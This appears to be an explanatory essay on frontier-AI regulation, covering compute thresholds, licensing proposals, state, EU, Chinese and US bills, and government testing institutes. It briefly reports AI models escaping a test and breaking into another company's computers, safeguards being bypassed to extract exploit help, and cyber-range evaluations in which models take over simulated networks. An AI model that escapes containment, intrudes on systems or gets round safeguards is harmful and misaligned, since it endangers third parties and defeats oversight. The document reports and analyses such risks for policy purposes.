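Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

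DeepSeek V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 and used less than a tenth as much training compute, yet it beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. The European presumption covers Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, but not V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24. The American threshold would cover neither. The Commission could still add V3 by decision, but someone would first have to recognize that it should be added.

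Reinforcement learning widened this gap. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what it had used to train V3, and the score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%. A 5% increase would rarely push a model over a legal compute threshold. Developers have since used far more compute for this stage. In July 2025, xAI reported that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took about as much compute as pre-training.

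A law that counted only the original training run could therefore miss half the computation. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this by also counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But 6ND no longer gives the total. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer then trains it on some of them, which takes six. The developer has to record both steps, and an outsider who knows only the size of the model and of its original training data will underestimate the total.

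Computation during use is harder to fit into a threshold. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, because the model only runs forward. A model would have to write 3D tokens, or about 47 trillion for Llama 3.1, before using it took as much compute as training it. A customer can therefore make a reasoning model think a thousand times longer about one problem, and the extra compute will be tiny compared with the law's threshold and won't change the training total.

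*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make the approach fail, because a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might not use most of it well, since the gains level off and researchers need a lot of time to get past such a plateau. But the paper also reports results from the ARC Prize, a visual puzzle contest, that kept improving as computation increased ten-thousandfold.

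If the legal total included the computation used to run a model, it would depend on the customer as well as the model, and a developer could not know at release whether the model was over the line. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that it might be possible to keep the 10^26 line and add a lower one for some systems. The lower line would make most sense for models trained to reason at length, because they gain most from extra computation and developers know which of their models these are.

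Distilled models are another gap, because most of the compute behind their abilities went into training a different model. The preamble of the EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data towards the total, which would include a teacher model's answers if the developer had generated them, but it does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. New York's original clause addressed distilled models more directly, but it would require officials to find out where a developer's data came from, and a company that had copied a rival's model against the rival's terms would have a strong reason to hide this. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of that used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

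A compute threshold is still useful because the models that first reach a new capability have mostly been large enough for it to cover. It is much less reliable for models that reach the same capability a year or two later.

### Fixed lines and moving technology

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. The first is that more models cross it as companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more new ones each year. The 10^26 figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. A regulator with enough staff to examine ten models a year would soon have to ignore most of the models the law covered.

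Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, which is Ho's best guess, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 will take 10^25 a year later. This is a reason to lower the threshold, even though the first trend is a reason to raise it.

The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, with a review at least every two years. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. If officials discovered that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help terrorists make a weapon, Congress would have to amend the act to lower the threshold and cover such models. The bill's sponsors have in effect decided that the act is more likely to cover too many companies than too few.

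An early version of California's SB 1047 tried to address the second trend. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the developer expected it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 in 2024. The threshold would then fall automatically as algorithms improved. Heim and Koessler discuss a similar alternative called "effective compute", which multiplies the actual number of operations by the gain in efficiency since some base year.

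Nobody knows how quickly efficiency improves. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 operations two years after the base year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the effective total is 9 × 10^25, just below the limit of 10^26. If it improves tenfold a year, the total is 10^27, ten times the limit. Published estimates differ by more than that, so a developer could avoid the law by choosing a low one. The California version depended on expected performance, which avoids this calculation but requires the developer to predict test results before training.

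A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. An agency could manage that number. But a model would no longer be covered once somebody else trained a large enough model, even if its own capabilities had not changed. The agency would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies now often keep secret.

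### Spending, revenue, users and tested capability

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating companies more and individual models less. The rules would cover any company that spent more than a certain amount a year on AI research or on compute. This deals with several of the problems above, because spending counts whether it goes on pre-training, reinforcement learning or experiments, and a company cannot escape the rules by dividing its work among several smaller models.

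Accountants can check spending, though they may disagree about what counts as AI spending. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation toward its threshold, so a company just below the threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers. The Act also combines the spending of companies under common control, so a large firm can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

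A spending test can miss capable developers that spend little. The large tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $1 billion over three years, and a company that copies published methods and distils other people's models might build something dangerous for less. This will become easier as algorithms improve. A fixed sum of money therefore goes out of date for the same reason as a fixed number of operations, though inflation slowly lowers the sum in real terms.

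A revenue threshold is even easier to check, and it protects small companies from rules they can't afford, but it measures only sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced that it would release no product before building superintelligence. A laboratory that kept to such a plan could spend tens of billions of dollars and have no revenue. Both higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act require revenue as well as spending, so neither would cover this laboratory, however advanced its models. Requiring either one instead of both would cover it, but would also cover any company with $50 million in sales that had trained, or started to train, one model above 10^26.

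Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission considers the number of users when deciding whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one user may be enough to cause it. A model that its developer uses only internally has no customers, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model once people have copied it to their own machines.

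Tested capability is the measure closest to what regulators care about. For example, a law could cover any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, regardless of its size or developer. This would include distilled models and unexpectedly capable ones like V3, and would exclude large models with no dangerous abilities. It would also make Goertzel and Pitt's problem easier, since testing for one dangerous ability doesn't require a definition of general intelligence.

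But nobody can test a model until it has been built, and by then the developer may be using it or someone may have stolen it. Officials cannot test every model in the world, so they would still need an easy way to choose which ones to test. A test result can also become outdated when users give the model better tools or more time to work on each problem. For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats compute and capability thresholds as having different functions and does not recommend replacing one with the other.

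The FRONTIER Act sets numerical thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not for dangerous capabilities. Each large developer would have to define in its own safety framework how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department, and then assess its models against that threshold.

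## Has anyone made developers obtain a licence?

China comes closest to requiring a licence, since a company there must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens a chatbot to the public. No American or European law requires permission before a company trains or releases a frontier model, although the head of OpenAI asked Congress for such a rule in 2023. The Western laws that have passed mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents.

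Sotala and Yampolskiy expected that lobbyists would try to influence any bill, and that developers who thought the fears overblown would follow only the letter of the law. Since 2023, lobbying has helped remove the strongest parts of several bills, but it hasn't stopped legislatures from acting. Companies and campaigners have lobbied on both sides.

### How a licence would work

A licence requirement puts the burden of proof on the company. Normally a company may sell a product until an agency or a court finds something wrong with it. If the product needs a licence, the company must first show that the product is acceptable, and can't sell it while the agency is deciding.

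A licensing law needs a trigger, such as a compute threshold or a dangerous capability, and must specify which step requires permission. An agency can license training, which lets it act before the model exists but gives it nothing to test, or wait and license release, when it can test the finished model. It could also license the company, as banking regulators do, and examine the company's security, staff and procedures instead of any single model.

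The developer then submits evidence. For a frontier model, this would probably include tests of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, the results of attempts to get round its safeguards, and an account of how the company protects the weights. Officials check the evidence themselves or rely on approved auditors. They can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as allowing only vetted customers to use the model or barring the developer from publishing its weights.

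After release, the developer reports accidents and major changes to the agency. It might have to apply again if it gives the model new tools, since the original tests were done without them. If something goes wrong, the agency suspends or withdraws the licence, and the developer switches the model off.

Withdrawing a licence has no effect on copies of weights that the developer has already published. So for an open-weight model, nearly all the protection has to come from the agency's first decision on whether to grant the licence, which it makes when it knows least about how people will use the model.

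### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take licences away. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and wanted independent experts to audit the results. But Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

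That July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model after release, and models spread quickly once someone publishes or steals the weights. They wanted governments to set safety standards and make developers register and report. Enforcement could start with voluntary compliance, then add supervisors who could impose fines, and then require licences for release, and perhaps for training, if weaker measures were not enough.

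Later the same month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Senate that he strongly disagreed with commentators who, like the early pessimists, thought AI impossible to regulate (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He said that governments regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches fairly successfully, and that in each case the provider has to show that the product meets safety criteria before selling it. If an AI company could not do this, he said, "so be it". He called for licensing providers and registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs.

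Russell admitted that nobody could write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival, or specify a safe design for AI as engineers can for a standard nuclear plant. He proposed banning specific behaviour instead. Regulators would take a system off the market immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on biological weapons or defamed real people. A system that followed these rules could still be unsafe, but the rules would force companies to learn how to control what they sell.

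Some of these rules were stricter than they sound. In the same testimony, Russell said ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of taking part in bribery. Under his rule on defamation, OpenAI would have had to withdraw ChatGPT at once. An agency that enforced the rule literally in 2023 would probably have forced all chatbots off the market, and Congress was unlikely to accept that.

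Russell also doubted that licences would be enough, because he thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. Like Gwern, he focused on the few companies that make advanced chips. Computers could be designed to run only programs with a signature from an authorised producer or, better, a mathematical proof of safety that the chip could check. The second method would not need a licensing authority, but it would require proofs for programs that nobody understands well enough to prove safe. Russell conceded that the change would be "a huge lift" for everyone involved.

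In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. Companies would need a licence from an independent body to develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control its data and report accidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue.

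In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a law that would have required permits for the most capable systems. The draft also included hardware monitoring, criminal liability and emergency powers, according to *RTFB*, a review of the text by the writer Zvi. At the end of that year, senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress to create an AI Safety Review Office, which would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and the companies that rent out computing power. Neither proposal became law. When Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subject in September 2025, they proposed a federal testing programme that developers would have to join before releasing an advanced model, but would not have to pass with any particular result.

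### Would licences protect the companies that have them?

Many people suspected that Altman wanted a licence because OpenAI could afford one and its competitors couldn't. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models. An agency might also come to serve the companies it regulates, since it would depend on them for information and often for staff.

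Supporters reply that a licence for frontier models would apply only to companies that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so the fee and paperwork would hardly affect who can compete. Russell added that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a restaurant owner, a new AI company would not know what inspectors will look for. If the standards are vague, the companies that helped to write them have an advantage.

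Altman's later testimony counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company that expected a licence to shut out its competitors would have had good reason to keep asking for one. But an agency could still gradually adopt the industry's views, even if every company had opposed it at the start.

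Open-weight developers object more specifically that they could not meet many of the conditions an agency might attach to a licence, such as monitoring users or recalling a model. Meta and many startups argued that such rules would in effect ban open models, which they said let outside researchers study AI and keep a few companies from controlling it. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead.

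One reply is to set the licensing threshold high enough to exempt most open models, and to let a developer publish weights once a closed version has been used for a while without trouble. The evidence has also changed since 2024, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show. But the best open-weight models come from China, so an American licence would mostly restrict Meta and Amazon, while their customers could still download Chinese models such as Kimi.

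The remaining objection is that nobody knows what a developer should have to prove. It also applies to rules other than licences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises it against OpenAI's plan for a federal law, arguing that the plan's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist".

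Anderljung and colleagues wanted the standards to come first, and Russell wanted an agency that could revise its rules without waiting for Congress. He noted that the EU had to add a new section to its AI Act during drafting because legislators had not considered large language models when they began. But flawed tests would do more damage under a licence than under a reporting law. The agency blocks a harmless model if a test is too strict, and the public assumes that an approved model is safe even if the test was too weak. Under a reporting law, the developer only publishes the results, so other people can draw their own conclusions.

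### California and New York

California's SB 1047, the first serious attempt at a state law, would not have required developers to get a licence. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model's weights, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have assessed that risk itself, and the state's attorney general could have sued if it judged wrongly. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

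OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. In August 2024 its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that Anthropic and others had asked for. The amendments removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

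SB 53, which replaced it, is mainly a disclosure law. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer has to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require audits or let officials block a model.

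A developer can therefore release a model that its own report describes as risky, as long as the report is honest and the company has followed its framework. The law works by making companies keep their promises, so it requires little of a company whose framework promises little.

New York's RAISE Act followed the same path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Governor Hochul got legislators to agree to replace this ban with duties close to California's. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, much less time than California allows. The act takes effect in January 2027.

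Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier safety frameworks.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act also lets a developer release a model without approval, but officials can act afterwards. All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold.

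These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Much of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but following it is the easiest way to show that they comply with the law. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk sends the Commission a report on the model's safety before release. The report resembles a licence application, except that the company can release the model without waiting for an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter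 on safety, and Meta refused.

Lobbying affected this law too. *Time* magazine reported that in 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems as high-risk. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct. The Act kept the binding rules in a lighter form. It is the strongest enacted Western law on frontier models, because an official can order a company to take a model off the market.

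### China's permission for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. A company applies to its provincial internet regulator, and the application then goes to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officially this is a filing, not a licence, but companies wait for it to go through before they open to the public. Baidu and several others launched their chatbots at the end of August 2023, once the regulator had cleared them.

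A Chinese standards committee set out the evidence a company needs in technical requirements published in 2024. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The company must also sample its training data and reject any source with too much illegal or harmful material.

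The test can use such clear numbers because most of it concerns speech: whether the model calls for the overthrow of the government, spreads discrimination or gives out private information. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might pass. The rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could build an AGI and use it internally without registering it.

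China is addressing catastrophic risks separately, by extending its emergency planning to advanced AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The plan has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), but officials had yet to work out concrete mechanisms for the first two. The paper suggests filling the gap with safety policies like those Western developers publish, under which a company tests for dangerous capabilities before release and decides in advance how to respond if it finds them.

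Even in China the rules became milder before they took effect. A draft of April 2023 would have required everything that a model generated to be true and accurate, which no language model could manage. Under the final version, companies must take effective steps towards accuracy. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had registered 302 services, so requiring prior permission has not stopped Chinese companies from selling AI. That is some evidence against the claim that any approval system would stifle the industry. It doesn't show what would happen if companies also needed approval to train models, or if the best models often failed the tests.

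### How Washington blocked two models without a licensing law

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to make it find security flaws and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

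Days before the month's first legislative draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order that made federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary, Roll Call reported. The government may have gone further in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

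If ARI is right, American developers have needed a kind of permission since 2026, but without the parts that make a licence predictable. A company can't prepare evidence for a standard it hasn't seen, and officials have no deadline to answer. ARI wants Congress to pass a law, so it has a reason to describe the present arrangement as arbitrary. But the June episode alone shows that the government can take a leading model offline quickly.

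### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text of these bills. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The 269-page draft included sections on jobs and cybersecurity. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. In July they introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act.

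The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to register, write a safety framework and hire an outsider each year to check that they follow it. The largest would have to keep an "independent verification organisation" under contract to judge whether their precautions are good enough, and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

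Under the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, such an organisation would apply for its licence by submitting a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. A new official in the Commerce Department would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The official must revoke the licence if the organisation stops following its plan, its methods become obsolete, or models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the organisation can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix that the developer failed to make.

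This cleverly avoids the problem of premature standards, because applicants propose the tests and officials only judge them. It also gives an auditor a reason to report bad news. But the auditor would be immune from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed, whereas Scherer's scheme relied on the threat of liability. The standard is also loose, because it treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected enormous benefits could therefore justify a risk that no nuclear regulator would accept.

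The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk that the model would contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order by then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

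According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, and the developer could then go to court in Washington. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. A company that barely qualified for the top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, would take in about $4.6 million a day, so it could not treat such a fine as a routine expense. The maximum fine for breaching the ordinary audit and reporting duties would be $1 million a day.

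Under this system, a model goes back on sale if the Secretary does nothing, whereas a licence would keep it off sale until somebody approved it. The difference matters most when officials are unsure, which is likely to be often. But an emergency order could cover a model during training or inside the company, while many licensing proposals cover only release. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people acting with them, so it would do little about strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

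*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a narrower bill that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on the same day in July. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, much as SB 1047 and Russell had proposed. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency. Roll Call reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

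Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. One of the models was not yet on the market, so Russell's rule about withdrawing products would not have applied to it. A law meant to prevent such incidents has to cover what developers do before release.

Senate leaders have been negotiating their own bill. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan, the negotiators are the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September they had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

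Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block a model. It uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion, but limits the causes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises the leaked text. The government would then have to persuade a court before it could block the model.

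Hashim argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June, the Commerce Department needed only its existing export powers to take Anthropic's own models offline, which supports his argument. The FRONTIER Act raises a similar question, because its emergency orders would become the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Act would at least leave that decision with the Secretary rather than a judge.

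The Senate's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023 because it would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act relies instead on safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers, and would let states pass stricter laws. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 and were still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

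None of these bills had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. Targeted News Service reported that in November Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text still to follow.

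| Law or proposal | Type | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Disclosure, audit | A court, at the attorney general's request | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Nobody | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Nobody | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, power to block | European Commission | In force |
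| China's Interim Measures | Prior permission, for services to the public | Internet regulators | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audit, power to block | Secretary of Commerce | Sponsors revising the text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to block | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| Senate leaders' draft | Duty of care, power to block | The government, subject to a court challenge | No text published by mid-September |
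| Anthropic's draft | Audit, power to block | A court, at the government's request | Anthropic promised revisions in October |
| SAFE AI Act | Disclosure, audit, power to block | The federal government, in an emergency | Outline published in November |
| MONITOR Act | Prior permission | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Before Congress |

### What lobbying changed

The state laws fit the early prediction best. In both California and New York, legislators passed a bill that forbade releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the laws that have taken effect or soon will don't include that rule. Companies had lobbied hard against both bills. But Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing California's bill, and Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, so it is hard to say how much of the change the lobbying caused.

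They also tried to punish legislators. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

The early writers did not foresee how much pressure there would be for stricter rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society groups and labour all opposed the Great American AI Act. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against overriding state laws. Seven weeks after the first draft, the sponsors returned with a stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours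 and created a public register of large developers. It also overrode fewer state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

Safety campaigners also persuaded Anthropic to promise to revise its draft bill, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

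The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act still reassured smaller companies that the bill would not cover them. Representative Scott Franklin said it covered only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, Ripon Advance reported. Those companies now accept more regulation than Sotala and Yampolskiy might have expected, but they do not accept licensing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, proposed evaluations, transparency reports and outside audits, although the company had asked for a licensing agency three years earlier.

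## Do governments know enough to judge advanced AI?

Governments now know enough to test whether a model can do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into a company's network. They can't yet specify what would make an advanced model safe, and neither can the companies that build the models. So McGinnis was partly right in 2010 that government "lacks the knowledge" to set requirements for friendly AI. Several governments have since hired people to develop that knowledge.

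### The testing institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had received £100 million that spring. The institute is a directorate of the science department, so it answers to ministers. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It hired people from the companies it tests, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became its research director in 2024. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, leaving out bias and free speech.

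In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

The American institute also dates from November 2023 and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. It also assesses foreign models and argues against foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies.

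Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of such bodies in San Francisco in November 2024. The member countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network has no inspectors and can't give orders. It works on common testing methods, and in one joint exercise its members tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. They were more interested in how to run such a test than in the scores. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

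### How an evaluation works

An institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed model, but it can download an open-weight model without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A tester who gets only the public version of a model will mostly measure how well its filters work, so AISI asks developers to switch the filters off.

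The testers then choose a dangerous capability to test. Hacking is the easiest because a computer can check whether the model obtained a protected file. Biology is much harder because nobody will let a model help make a pathogen to see whether its instructions work. Testers have to rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, then judge how well the results indicate whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

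The simplest hacking tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a hidden piece of data. Each puzzle tests one or two skills. A real attack requires dozens of steps in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. The model works on a range by itself for hours.

Because a score means little without a human comparison, AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert. It then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two models released soon afterwards beat the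 faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Finally, the institute reports to the developer and may publish some of its findings, without details that would help an attacker.

### Published results

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

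AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no planted route, and its builders followed many of the practices security experts recommend to companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

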